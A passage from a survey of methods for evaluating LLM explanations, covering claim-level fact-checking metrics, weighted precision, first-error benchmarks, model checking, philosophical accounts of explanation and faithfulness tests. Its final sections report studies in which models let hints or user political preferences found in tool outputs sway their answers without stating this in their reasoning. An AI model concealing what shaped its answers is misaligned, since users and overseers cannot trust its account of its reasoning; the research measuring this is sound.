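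The stronger GPT-5.1 more often made the opposite mistake of rejecting supported sentences. In the full ElementCheck system, it rejected 79.8% of unsupported sentences but accepted only 67.0% of supported ones. If 80% of an explanation's sentences are supported, then at these error rates its measured precision would average about 92% with the simple GPT-4o-mini setup and about 58% with the GPT-5.1 system. Precision scores from different checkers are therefore not comparable, and a score is hard to interpret without the checker's error rates.

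Splitting text into claims introduces few errors, at least for simple factual text. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports a manual check of 410 claims that an LLM had extracted. Only one misrepresented the original text, though another 13 made no sense without the surrounding sentences.

Checking can still go wrong when the evidence doesn't match how the claims were split. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes compound claims that a checker accepted after finding evidence for only one part. According to *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting helps when each small claim has its own evidence and a reliable verdict, but it can have no effect or do harm when the evidence is coarse or the verdicts are noisy. Splitting can also lose the word "because",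 so a checker confirms both events without checking whether one caused the other.

### Leaving things out

An LLM can raise its precision by saying less. Min and colleagues acknowledged this, and their score also ignores questions that a model declines to answer. The usual remedy is to add recall, which requires a list of points that a good answer should contain:

claim recall = needed points covered ÷ all needed points

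F1 then combines precision and recall as it does for ROUGE. A very short answer gets low recall, and a long answer full of guesses gets low precision.

The difficulty is deciding what belongs on the list. SAFE avoided the question by setting a target number of supported claims, which rewards any true claims, whether or not they are the ones the reader needs. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, build an actual list. An LLM extracts facts from documents about the question, and a program merges duplicates. An LLM judge then rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for how central it is to the topic. The two ratings together give the fact's importance, which can serve as a weight:

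weighted recall = total importance of the facts covered ÷ total importance of all the facts

On LongFact, a set of questions that call for long answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made about eight claims for every fact on the list. It had the highest unweighted recall of six models (44.4%) and the lowest precision (28.6%). GPT-4o-mini made about five claims per fact and had nearly the same recall (42.6%) with the highest precision (38.6%), so most of Gemini's extra claims added little recall.

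The absolute figures need more caution. On biographies, no model had a precision above 14.1%, although human checkers had given ChatGPT 58.3% three years earlier on the same set of people. Newer models are unlikely to be that much worse. More likely, the retrieved passages lacked the evidence, since unsupported claims far outnumbered contradicted ones. Jafari and colleagues warn that missing or conflicting evidence can distort the list of facts. For explanations meant for students, a teacher's marking scheme would be a safer list.

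### Eight claims, one of them false

Suppose someone asks an LLM why the space shuttle Challenger broke apart, and its explanation makes eight claims:

1. Challenger took off from Florida on 28 January 1986.
2. It carried seven people.
3. The morning was unusually cold.
4. The shuttle had two solid-fuel boosters.
5. It broke apart 73 seconds after launch.
6. One of its main engines exploded and destroyed it.
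7. A presidential commission investigated.
8. No shuttle flew again until 1988.

Seven of the eight claims are true, so precision is 87.5%. But the sixth claim, the only one that answers the question, is false. The main engines didn't explode. Cold had stiffened the rubber seals in a booster joint, and hot gas escaped through the joint and burned into the external fuel tank.

One repair is to weight each claim by how much the conclusion depends on it:

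weighted precision = total weight of the supported claims ÷ total weight of all claims

We can set each claim's weight by asking whether the answer would still hold if the claim were false. It would if the date or crew size were wrong, but not if the cause were wrong. If we give a weight of 1 to the claims the answer depends on and 0 to the others, weighted precision is 0/1, or 0%.

A softer scheme could give the cause a weight of w and every other claim a weight of 1. The score is then 7/(7 + w), which is 58% when w is 5 and falls below 50% only when w exceeds 7. With w still at 5, adding eight more true details about the shuttle would raise the score from 58% to 75%.

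| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claim precision | 7/8 | 87.5% |
| Weighted precision, cause counts five times | 7/12 | 58% |
| Weighted precision, only the cause counts | 0/1 | 0% |
| Recall | 1/4 | 25% |
| F1 (claim precision and recall) | 2 × 0.875 × 0.25 ÷ 1.125 | 39% |

The recall in the table assumes four needed points: the cold morning, the stiffened seals, the escaping gas and the burning of the tank. The explanation covers only the cold. The one-sentence answer "The morning was unusually cold" would have the same recall and a precision of 100%.

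*All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) tested this problem on LLM answers to 6,733 questions. GPT-4o made two altered copies of each answer, one with the key fact falsified and one with it removed. An LLM also labelled each claim as vital, okay or less important to the question, regardless of whether it was true. The table shows average results for questions with a single right answer.

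| Score | Original | Key fact falsified | Key fact removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 82.6% | 76.6% | 82.8% |
| Precision of vital claims | 72.8% | 48.7% | 72.2% |
| Recall of vital points | 52.4% | 36.7% | 27.5% |
| Answers with an unsupported vital claim | 45.0% | 89.5% | 42.2% |

FActScore fell by only six points when the answer was made wrong, and didn't fall at all when the answer was removed. Flagging any answer with an unsupported vital claim caught almost 90% of the falsified answers, but it also flagged 45% of the originals. Some of those originals presumably contained real errors, while others may have been flagged because the checker made a mistake or lacked evidence. The flag was less useful for open-ended questions, where it caught 74% of the falsified answers but also flagged 53% of the originals. Answers to these questions had an average of 11 vital claims, and a single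 unsupported one was enough to trigger the flag.

Wanner and colleagues don't settle how to weight the claims. They tried lowering the weight steadily from the most important claim to the least, but note that this assumes a strict ranking, which most answers don't have. For explanations, the structure of the reasoning can help set the weights because it shows which claims the conclusion depends on.

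### Where does the reasoning first go wrong?

Some explanations are chains of reasoning, in which each step is supposed to follow from earlier ones. Suppose an LLM explains why a traveller will catch a connecting train:

1. The first train leaves at 9:40 and takes 50 minutes.
2. So it arrives at 10:20.
3. The connecting train leaves at 10:25.
4. So the traveller has five minutes to change.

The first train arrives at 10:30, so step 2 is the first error. Step 4 is also false, but it follows from steps 2 and 3. An explanation can also contain only true claims and still reason badly. In "Whales are mammals, and mammals breathe air, so whales live in the sea", every claim is true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from the other two. A checker therefore needs to examine the facts and the inferences separately.

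*When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes a system that does this. An LLM identifies which earlier steps each step relies on. The system retrieves evidence for factual claims and translates inferences into formulas for Z3, a program that tests whether logical statements are consistent. The dependencies between steps also show which later steps an error affects. They could be used to weight claims when calculating claim precision, since they show which claims the conclusion relies on.

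It's often unclear whether to count a step as wrong when it only repeats an earlier mistake, so benchmarks usually ask for the first error. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LSR-Ben*, collected 3,595 LLM solutions to problems in science and logic. Three people looked for the first wrong step in each solution, and the researchers discarded about 15% of the solutions, mostly because the annotators couldn't agree. A checker must name the exact step or declare the whole solution correct. Its score is again an F1, this time calculated from two accuracies:

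first-error F1 = 2 × A × B ÷ (A + B)

A is the share of flawed solutions in which the checker finds the exact first error, and B is the share of correct solutions that it declares correct. A checker that accepts every solution as correct has an A of 0, so its F1 is 0.

Sun and colleagues compared general LLMs with *process reward models*, which are trained specifically to score reasoning steps. They also ran the same models on ProcessBench, an older mathematics benchmark.

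| Checker | Mathematics | Science and logic |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, with extended reasoning | 84.4 | 64.4 |
| GPT-5.5, with extended reasoning | 80.1 | 58.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model | 78.3 | 37.4 |

A good score in mathematics is therefore weak evidence that a checker can handle an explanation in biology. The checkers also fail in different ways. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5.5 flagged a step before the real error in 41.7% of flawed solutions and missed the real error in 18.1%. The process reward model flagged a step too early in 16.6% and missed the real error in 56.7%. Someone who wants a list of steps for an expert to inspect might accept GPT-5.5's false alarms, but neither model should be used alone to certify an explanation.

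Length makes the task harder. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) contains records of LLMs using tools over many steps. On the longest quarter of them, models' accuracy at finding the first error fell by 11 to 22 percentage points. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) concerns a related difficulty, that a mistake may become visible only several steps after it occurs. In the train example, a traveller would notice the problem on the platform, after relying on step 4, but would need to correct step 2.

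### Explanations with an exact checker

In a few settings, a program can work out the right answer, so there is no need to search for evidence or ask an LLM for a verdict. For example, a program can score the sign accuracy of letters about refused loans because it has the SHAP values. Explanations of a system that answers questions by passing data between components can also be scored this way. *Towards LLM-Generated Explanations for Component-Based Knowledge Graph Question Answering Systems* (Schiese, Perevalov and Both, 2025) had LLMs explain what each component had done, and scored the explanations item by item against the component's recorded output.

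Gross and Spieker (2026), in *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, apply the idea to LLMs that explain another system's decisions, such as a robot's choice of route. They describe the robot's surroundings as a set of states, with the probability that each action leads from one state to another. A *model checker*, a program that analyses every reachable state, then computes the best possible chance of reaching the goal from each state s, written V(s). The value of taking action a in state s is:

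Q(s, a) = sum of P(s′) × V(s′) over all possible next states s′

P(s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. V(s) is 1 at the goal and otherwise equals the highest Q(s, a) among the actions available in s.

Suppose a robot on a slippery floor tries to move right. It succeeds with probability 0.8 and slides up or down with probability 0.1 each. If its best chance of reaching the goal is 0.9 from the square on the right, 0.5 from the square above and 0 from the hole below, then moving right gives it a chance of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.77. The statement that moving right was the robot's best option is true if no other action gives it a higher chance, so we can score the statement without judging how convincing it sounds.

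Gross and Spieker used seven such environments, including a river-crossing puzzle, a stock market and a job-scheduling task. They asked three LLMs which action was best or worst in a state, which of two states was safer, and whether the goal was still reachable. They used the model checker's results to select questions likely to be difficult. Qwen3.5 answered 85% correctly, Gemma 4 31B 70% and the much smaller Gemma 3 1B 43%, while random answers scored 51%.

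Average scores again hide large differences between tasks. Qwen3.5 scored 99% on river crossing, a famous puzzle it may have seen in training, but 59% on job scheduling, where random answers scored 53%. Gemma 3 1B's below-chance result depended on how the questions were chosen, since it scored 55% on randomly selected ones.

The LLMs in this test gave short answers in a fixed format rather than writing explanations, despite the paper's title. The questions were about the best possible behaviour, not the decisions of a particular robot. Gross and Spieker argue that a model must pass this test to explain well, because a model that doesn't know which action is best can't soundly explain why an action was good. However, a model that passes could still write a misleading explanation.

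Before a program can check free prose exactly, someone must translate it into a form the program accepts. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025) reports that GPT-5 translated plain-language plans into formal models well enough for a model checker to classify them with an F1 of 96.3%. The plans came from a simplified dataset, and an explanation with vague words like "risky" would be harder to translate. The model checker's proof applies only to the translation, so a mistranslated explanation can still get the wrong verdict.

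Exact checking is also impossible when nobody knows the answer yet. *Biomedical Hypothesis Explainability with Graph-Based Context Retrieval* (Tyagin, Valipour et al., 2025) breaks explanations of possible medical discoveries into subject–verb–object claims and looks for each one in a network of known relationships. If a claim isn't there, another program estimates its plausibility and accepts it if it ranks in the top 10% of a set that also contains randomly generated pairs of related concepts. This is a sensible way to choose hypotheses to investigate, but the accepted claims may still be false.

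### LExT: one score for everything

Shailya, Rajpal and colleagues (2025), in *LExT*, tried to combine truth, stability and faithfulness in a single score for medical explanations. LExT stands for Language Explanation Trustworthiness. It averages several measurements into a plausibility score P and several others into a faithfulness score F, then subtracts a penalty when P and F differ:

LExT = (P + F)/2 − (P − F)²/(2(P + F)) = 2PF/(P + F)

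LExT is the harmonic mean of P and F, the same formula as F1. For Llama 3 8B on questions about pain treatment, P was 0.76 and F was 0.58, so LExT was 0.66. Gemma 7B had a slightly higher P of 0.79, but its F was 0.23, so its LExT was 0.36. The formula prevents a high P from hiding a low F. Whether LExT measures trustworthiness depends on what P and F contain.

P doesn't involve human readers, so it isn't plausibility in the usual sense. Half of it is "correctness", which is mainly the similarity between the LLM's explanation and an expert's. Similarity is a poor guide to truth, as Shailya and colleagues noticed when a blank explanation scored 0.31 and a string of gibberish scored 0.88. They therefore multiply it by a weight:

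weight = (share of the explanation's medical terms that also occur in the expert's)^0.2

The gibberish contained no medical terms, so its score fell to 0. But according to one of the reference explanations, doctors often recommend morphine for acute pain in a certain type of heart attack. An LLM that wrote "never" instead of "often" would still get the full weight, because it would use all the same medical terms.

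The other half of P is consistency, calculated as 1 minus the variance of the similarity scores when the LLM answers the same question repeatedly or in different wordings. The variance of numbers between 0 and 1 can't exceed 0.25, so consistency can't fall below 0.75. In an example from Shailya and colleagues, a coherent explanation scored 0.87 and a later, nonsensical answer to the same question scored 0.32. A model that alternated between the two would still have a consistency of about 0.92. All six models they tested scored above 0.96, so this half of P raises every model's score and barely distinguishes between them.

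F has weaknesses too. One of its three parts has the LLM judge whether its explanation can answer questions that another LLM wrote from that same explanation. This tests whether the explanation answers questions about itself, not whether it describes what led to the model's answer. Another part removes important words from the prompt and gives credit when the LLM replies "unknown". Meditron, a medical model, did well on this part for the pain questions because it tended to reply "unknown" by default.

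A single score makes it easy to rank models, but someone deciding whether to rely on an explanation needs to know what is wrong with it. A LExT score of 0.36 could come from a false medical claim, a missing medical term or an unfaithful account of the model's reasoning, and each would need a different correction.

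## When do true statements still fail to explain?

Even a perfect claim checker would leave one question open, which is whether the true statements explain anything. Suppose a shop has two freezers side by side. One night the ice cream in the left freezer melts, because a torn door seal lets in warm air, while the ice cream in the right freezer stays frozen. The owner gives an LLM the freezers' records and asks why only the left one failed. It replies:

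> The ice cream in the left freezer was organic, and organic ice cream melts when it gets warm. The freezer's compressor ran all night, and compressors give off heat. The temperature alarm had been sounding since 2 a.m. It was the hottest night of the year.

Every statement is true, so claim precision is 100%, but the owner still doesn't know why the left freezer failed and the right one didn't. Philosophers of science have studied what such explanations lack, and researchers can turn the philosophers' answers into tests.

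### The man who took birth-control pills

In 1948 Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that explaining an event means giving an argument that shows it was to be expected. The premises must be true and include a general law, and the conclusion must follow from them. Hempel later allowed arguments that only make the conclusion highly probable.

Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, showed that an argument can meet all these conditions and explain nothing. John Jones takes his wife's birth-control pills regularly. Every man who does so avoids pregnancy, so Jones avoids pregnancy. The premises are true and the conclusion follows, but Jones would not have become pregnant without the pills either. Salmon's diagnosis is that the pills are irrelevant because they leave the probability of the outcome unchanged. A fact C is relevant to an event E only if:

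P(E | C) ≠ P(E)

P(E | C) is the probability of E given C. The remark about organic ice cream fails this condition, since ordinary ice cream would have melted too.

But comparing overall probabilities can hide a real cause or suggest a false one. *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation* (van Fraassen, 1980) repeats an example by the philosopher Nancy Cartwright in which smokers have the same overall rate of heart disease as everyone else, because more of them exercise. Smoking still raises the risk from 1/8 to 1/6 among people who exercise, and from 3/4 to 1 among people who don't. Conversely, a university may admit a smaller share of women than of men only because more women apply to departments that reject most applicants. Once we know which department a rejected woman applied to, her sex doesn't help explain the rejection. Anyone testing whether a factor is relevant therefore has to hold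 the other causes fixed.

An *irrelevant-premise test* scores the reasons in an explanation:

relevance rate = cited reasons that change the probability of the outcome ÷ all cited reasons

Researchers can test a metric by adding a true but irrelevant sentence to an explanation and checking that the score doesn't rise. Claim precision, the share of claims that are true, fails this test whenever the original explanation contains an error, because adding true claims increases that share.

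### The flagpole and its shadow

Relevance is symmetric. If C changes the probability of E, then E changes the probability of C, so a relevance test can't distinguish a cause from its effect. The standard example is a flagpole, which Salmon, in *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, credits to the philosopher Sylvain Bromberger. When the sun is at an angle θ above the horizon, the height of the pole and the length of its shadow are related by:

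height = shadow × tan θ

Given the sun's angle, we can calculate the length of a pole's shadow from the pole's height, or the height from the shadow. Both calculations satisfy Hempel's conditions for an explanation, but only the height explains the shadow. Salmon attributes the difference to causation, since the pole causes the shadow, not the other way around.

The LLM made this mistake about the compressor. Compressors do give off heat, but this one ran all night because the freezer was already warm.

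In a *reversed-cause test*, researchers write each explanation twice, once correctly and once with cause and effect swapped, and count how often a metric scores the correct version higher. Guessing would succeed half the time. ROUGE-1 gives "the compressor ran because the freezer warmed" and "the freezer warmed because the compressor ran" the same score because they contain the same words.

Van Fraassen argues that the direction of explanation depends on the context of the question. In his story, a nobleman's tower casts a long shadow over his terrace. A maid says that the nobleman killed a woman he loved and built the tower just high enough for its shadow to reach the spot where he had declared his love. The shadow seems to explain the tower's height here, but the nobleman's wish for such a shadow determined the height, and that wish came before the tower. The story therefore doesn't show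 an effect explaining its cause. People who write reversed-cause tests still need to establish what caused what in each case, because a general rule that towers explain shadows would mark the maid's account as wrong.

### What if this had been different?

Woodward holds in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* (1997) that an explanation must let us work out how the outcome would have differed under other conditions. The relevant changes are *interventions*, which change a factor X, affect the outcome only through X, and are not correlated with the outcome's other causes.

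A barometer shows why the definition needs these restrictions. Its reading is relevant to a storm and falls before it, but a drop in air pressure causes both. Moving the needle by hand would neither cause nor prevent a storm. Likewise, disconnecting the freezer's alarm would not have saved the ice cream.

Woodward also distinguishes generalisations that still hold under interventions from those that just happen to be true. "All the coins in my pocket are dimes" may be true, but a penny put in the pocket would stay a penny and make the sentence false. A claim checker would accept the sentence as it stands, even though the sentence can't explain why any particular coin is a dime.

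To score an explanation this way, researchers can ask someone who has read it to predict the results of several changes:

what-if accuracy = correct predictions ÷ all predictions

Some of the questions should involve changes that don't affect the outcome, or a reader who always predicts a different outcome would score well. Arunkumar used this type of test when he asked judges whether changing the cited facts would get an application approved. A rule program supplied the correct answers.

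The LLM that wrote an explanation shouldn't choose the questions used to test it. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) reports that when LLMs are asked what changes to an input would alter their own answers, they tend to offer trivial changes. It also reports a trade-off between finding changes that work and keeping them small. If an LLM tells a rejected applicant that an income of ten million would have secured the loan, that is probably true, but it gives the applicant little idea of how much income would have been enough.

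### Why this and not that?

The hot night passes the what-if test, because the ice cream might have survived a cooler one. But the right freezer stood in the same hot room, so the heat can't explain why only the left freezer failed.

Lipton argues in *Making a Difference* that many why-questions have the form "why this rather than that?" A farmer may blame a famine in India on drought, while a World Health Organization official blames the government's failure to store food. Both can be right, because the drought explains why the famine happened that year rather than in another, and the failure to store food explains why it happened in India rather than in another country that also had a drought. For Lipton, a good answer cites a cause of what happened that has no counterpart in the comparison case. If Smith developed paresis, a late effect of syphilis, and Jones didn't, Smith's untreated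 syphilis explains the difference only if Jones didn't also have untreated syphilis.

A *contrast test* keeps the event the same and changes the comparison. The seal should get credit when the owner asks why the left freezer failed and the right one didn't, and the heat should get credit when the owner asks why it failed that night and not the night before. With two possible outcomes, E and F, we can measure how far a reason C favours E:

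shift in odds = [P(E | C) ÷ P(F | C)] ÷ [P(E) ÷ P(F)]

Suppose that, before we know about the torn seal, the left and right freezers are equally likely to be the one that fails. Learning that the night was hot leaves the odds at 1 to 1, so the shift is 1. If learning about the seal makes the left freezer 20 times as likely as the right to be the one that fails, the shift is 20.

Van Fraassen describes this kind of favouring but declines to give a formula for it. He also doubts that it is useful to combine it with the answer's probability of being true in a single number. Lipton leaves open what to do when two cases differ in several ways at once. This is a practical reason to use cases with known causes, where researchers can change one factor at a time.

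### Stories from phones and sensors

Often nobody knows the true cause, so a researcher can only check whether the evidence supports the cause that the explanation gives. *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for explanations of people's phone and sensor data. It uses the term *epistemic overreach* for an explanation that implies more than its evidence can justify.

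The study covered 829 unusual days from three datasets about US college students. A day was unusual if a student's activity, sleep or mood was at least one standard deviation below that student's recent average. Three small models (GPT-5-nano, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-7B) explained each day six times, once for each combination of three amounts of evidence and two prompts, producing 14,922 explanations. The "open" prompt asked what may have contributed to the unusual day. The "bounded" prompt also told the model to use only the listed evidence, acknowledge missing data, separate observations from inferences and express uncertainty.

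Claude Sonnet 4.6 then answered 16 yes-or-no questions about each explanation. They covered unsupported causes, missing context, overconfidence, errors of timing, and unsupported inferences about health or state of mind. The overreach score is the share of questions answered yes:

overreach score = problems found ÷ 16

| Average score, open → bounded | StudentLife | GLOBEM | CollegeExperience |
|---|---|---|---|
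| All models | 0.168 → 0.098 | 0.139 → 0.083 | 0.142 → 0.090 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.214 → 0.080 | 0.207 → 0.080 | 0.200 → 0.082 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.121 → 0.066 | 0.054 → 0.042 | 0.090 → 0.060 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.170 → 0.148 | 0.155 → 0.127 | 0.137 → 0.128 |

With the open prompt, explanations had between two and three of the 16 problems on average. The bounded prompt lowered the scores by 37% to 42%, but most of the improvement came from GPT-5-nano. The bounded prompt made Llama slightly worse in a few conditions where Llama already overreached very little.

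The averages understate the problem because four of the 16 questions concern timing, and the models almost never made timing errors. The answer was yes for 30% to 39% of the questions about causes and for 23% to 26% of those about confidence. A typical explanation described the data correctly and then added a cause. For example, when one student's mood rating fell from 3 to 2 to 1 over three days, GPT-5-nano reported the drop accurately but then offered causes that the data didn't support. Its explanation scored 0.438.

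Extra evidence didn't reliably help. In StudentLife, the open prompt scored 0.170 with the least evidence and 0.168 with the most, which included class schedules and deadlines. Zhu and colleagues suggest that such details give a model more material for a story without showing what caused the bad day. In the other two datasets, scores fell as the evidence increased.

To validate the rubric, two of the researchers independently applied it to 100 explanations. They agreed 75% of the time on whether an explanation contained any overreach, and their scores had a correlation of 0.82. They agreed on 86.3% of the individual questions, but most answers are no, and two people who each said yes to a random 15% of the questions would agree about 75% of the time. Their scores for the same explanation differed by 0.091 on average, which is more than the bounded prompt's average effect of 0.052 to 0.070.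 As with claim precision, the averages are more reliable than the score of a single explanation.

This validation shows that people can apply the rubric fairly consistently. But Claude produced all the scores in the table, and Zhu and colleagues don't report how well its answers matched the human ones. In the study by Chen, Chen and colleagues, LLM judges missed most of the edits that made a claim overreach, so these scores could be too low. They could also be too high, because the open prompt asked what *may* have contributed, and a model that mentions stress as one possibility is doing what the user asked. Zhu and colleagues reply that "may suggest stress" still overreaches when nothing in the data points to stress.

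A low overreach score doesn't mean an explanation is good. One explanation scored 0 by describing a student's low activity and long sleep without suggesting any cause. That is honest, and probably the best answer given the evidence, but it doesn't explain the day. If developers rewarded models only for low overreach scores, the models could learn to only describe the data. A fair test would include some cases where the evidence identifies a cause, and would penalise a model for failing to name it.

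### Predicting a decision and explaining it

A model can predict what people will do without identifying why they do it. Researchers have trained LLMs to predict people's choices between gambles and to write reasons for those choices. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, argues that success at this shows only that the model can predict decisions and write plausible rationales. A program that predicts choices and then adds familiar psychological terms would do both without identifying what led anyone to choose.

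Wang would credit an LLM with explaining decisions only when researchers have:

- stated what the explanation is about, such as sensitivity to losses or attention to certain information
- shown that it does better than rationales written by a system that merely knows the choice
- tested it with evidence suited to that target, such as an experiment or eye-tracking
- limited the conclusion to the tasks and people they studied

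Wang reports no experiment, but we can check the logic with an invented example. Ann and Bob each have £100, and both refuse a coin toss that would win or lose them £100. To Ann, losing a pound matters twice as much as gaining one, so the toss is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 200 = −50 to her. Bob cares only about his final total, and his satisfaction is its square root. The toss gives him 0.5 × √200, or about 7.1, compared with √100 = 10 if he refuses. An LLM that correctly predicts both refusals and explains them with "people hate losing money" sounds convincing, but its explanation is wrong for Bob.

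Now suppose they both start with nothing, and can choose between £90 for certain and a coin toss that pays £200 or nothing. Neither can lose money. Ann takes the toss, which is worth 100 to her. Bob takes the £90, because it is worth about 9.5 to him (√90), while the toss is still worth only 7.1. If Bob's only motive had been a dislike of losses, he would have taken the toss too.

The example supports Wang's main point, since the explanation was false even though the predictions were accurate and the reason was plausible. It also shows that the point depends on which predictions researchers test. More coin tosses of the original type would not have distinguished Ann from Bob, but removing the possibility of loss did. On Woodward's account, information explains something if it correctly answers a range of what-if questions. Someone who thinks prediction is what matters could therefore accept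 Wang's standard by requiring predictions about changed conditions. These predictions must come from the written explanation itself, because the LLM might predict Bob's new choice correctly while giving the wrong reason for it.

One objection is that people also give unreliable reasons for their decisions. Wang cites an experiment in which people confidently justified choices that the experimenters had secretly switched. This is a good reason to hold human explanations to the same standard, but it doesn't make an LLM's explanations more reliable. A stronger objection is that historians and biographers explain decisions that nobody can rerun. Wang allows natural experiments and comparisons over time as evidence, but says purely observational work may often produce only hypotheses. By that standard, many respected explanations of individual decisions are also hypotheses, which seems acceptable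 as long as readers know it.

### Can a partly false explanation be a good one?

Good explanations often simplify, and some of their statements are false if taken literally. Philosophers call a deliberate falsehood of this kind an *idealisation*. Woodward's main example of a successful explanation concerns the electric field around a long, straight, charged wire:

E = λ ÷ (2πε₀r)

E is the strength of the field, λ is the charge per metre, r is the distance from the wire and ε₀ is a constant. The formula is exact only for an infinitely long wire, and no such wire exists. Yet it correctly implies that doubling the charge doubles the field, and that replacing copper with iron makes no difference. For a 2-metre wire, the formula overestimates the field by only 0.005% at 1 centimetre from the middle, but by 41% at 1 metre.

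Woodward (2000) argues that in sciences with few strict laws, a generalisation can explain even if it holds only within a certain range. A metric that deducted marks for every statement that isn't exactly true would penalise textbook physics but give full marks to the account of the organic ice cream.

Anyone could excuse an error by calling it a simplification. What-if questions can test that excuse by showing whether the falsehood leads to wrong answers in the range the reader cares about. Suppose someone tells the shop owner that the cold leaked out through the torn seal. Strictly speaking, cold isn't a substance and can't leak, but an owner who believes the explanation will replace the seal and save the next delivery. An owner who concludes from the true remarks about the compressor that it was overheating the freezer might switch it off and lose all the stock.

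A metric should therefore penalise false statements according to how many wrong predictions they cause. It should also penalise true statements that imply a false cause, and explanations that omit their limits, such as one that presents the wire formula as valid at any distance. A simplification that is accurate enough for the reader's purpose should receive little or no penalty. The same explanation may then deserve different scores for different readers, since an engineer designing a better freezer needs to know how heat moves through a seal.

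## How can one test whether an explanation matches how the model reached its answer?

Suppose a user asks an LLM what 3! is and offers two options, (A) 3 and (B) 6. The LLM chooses B and explains that 1 × 2 × 3 = 6. The arithmetic is right, but the LLM could write the same explanation whether it multiplied the numbers, remembered the answer from its training data, or picked B because the user hinted at it.

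Fact-checking can't distinguish these cases, so researchers test faithfulness by experiment. They change the question or the written reasoning and check whether the effect on the model's answer matches what the explanation implies. Each kind of test makes an assumption about what a faithful explanation would contain, and these assumptions are the main reason the tests often disagree.

### Hints that go unmentioned

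In a hint test, researchers ask a multiple-choice question twice, once as it stands and once with a hint such as "Suggested answer is (A)". If the answer switches to the hinted option, they check whether the explanation mentions the hint:

acknowledgement rate = explanations that acknowledge the hint ÷ answers that the hint changed

Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023. They found that suggested answers and similar cues swayed models whose chains of thought never mentioned the cues. In 2025 Chen, Benton and colleagues tried six types of hint on two *reasoning models*, LLMs trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

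Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated this with 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of the six types of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints influenced 10,276 answers. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on the model's family and training than on its size.

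These rates also depend on how acknowledgements are classified. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress the information. A simpler possibility is that final answers are short and omit most of the reasoning, but a user who reads only the final answer misses the hint either way.

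Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, tested three closed models (ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5) on 100 medical exam questions. When they added a line naming a wrong option as correct, the models chose that option for 74% to 85% of the questions, and accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. Claude mentioned the wrong hint in 51% of its explanations, while ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did. The researchers detected mentions by searching for set phrases, so they may have missed subtle ones. They also counted explanations for answers that didn't follow the hint, so the 51% isn't directly comparable with Young's rates.

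In another experiment, the prompts included three example questions whose correct answer was always option B. No explanation mentioned this pattern, but it had almost no influence on the answers, since the models wrongly chose B for only 1% to 2% of the questions. Omitting a cue from an explanation is evidence of unfaithfulness only if the cue changed the answer.

*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) objects that a model can't be expected to mention a cue it doesn't recognise. That may be fair, but the reader still gets an incomplete account of how the model reached its answer.

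*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) raises a different objection, that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. One of its checks replaces each chain that failed a hint test with three dots and has the model answer again. If the answer changes, the chain contributed to the original answer. But a chain can contribute to an answer and still mislead. Suppose a hint leads a model to write a bad argument for option A, and the argument then leads it to choose A. The argument contributed to the answer, but a reader won't learn that the hint prompted it.

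### When the cue comes from an email

Most hint tests put the hint in the user's message. LLM agents also read emails, notes and search results through software tools, and can pick up the user's preferences there. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the location and form of a hint affect what the model discloses. In one scenario, a county board is voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees, and the model sees evidence of the user's political views. This evidence appears either in the user's message or in text returned by a tool, and it is either a plain summary or raw material, such as an email chain, from which the model must infer the preference.

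The researchers didn't count a mere mention of the preference as disclosure. The chain of thought had to state an intention to tailor the answer to it. They calculated:

cue-following rate = answers that follow the preference ÷ all answers given with a cue

verbalised commitment rate = answers whose reasoning states the intention ÷ answers that follow the preference

unverbalised adoption rate = cue-following rate × (1 − verbalised commitment rate)

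If half the answers follow the preference and the reasoning states the intention in 60% of those cases, the unverbalised adoption rate is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. To limit the influence of the model's existing opinions, the researchers counted only cases where it took no firm position without the cue.

All 15 open-weight models stated the intention less often when they got the preference from a tool or had to infer it than when it came from the user's message. The difference between tool and user message ranged from 0.08 for GLM 5.2 to 0.77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. OLMo's figure is less alarming because it seldom followed preferences that came from a tool. Unverbalised adoption, which takes this into account, was 0.03 to 0.21 higher for tools than for user messages.

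Models disclosed inferred preferences less often, and the difficulty of reading them doesn't fully explain why. At equal clarity, as rated by 11 of the models, verbalised commitment was still an estimated 0.13 to 0.14 higher for plain summaries. Telling models to name the source of every relevant piece of information narrowed the gap between tools and user messages in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mostly because unverbalised adoption rose for user messages, which is not an improvement.

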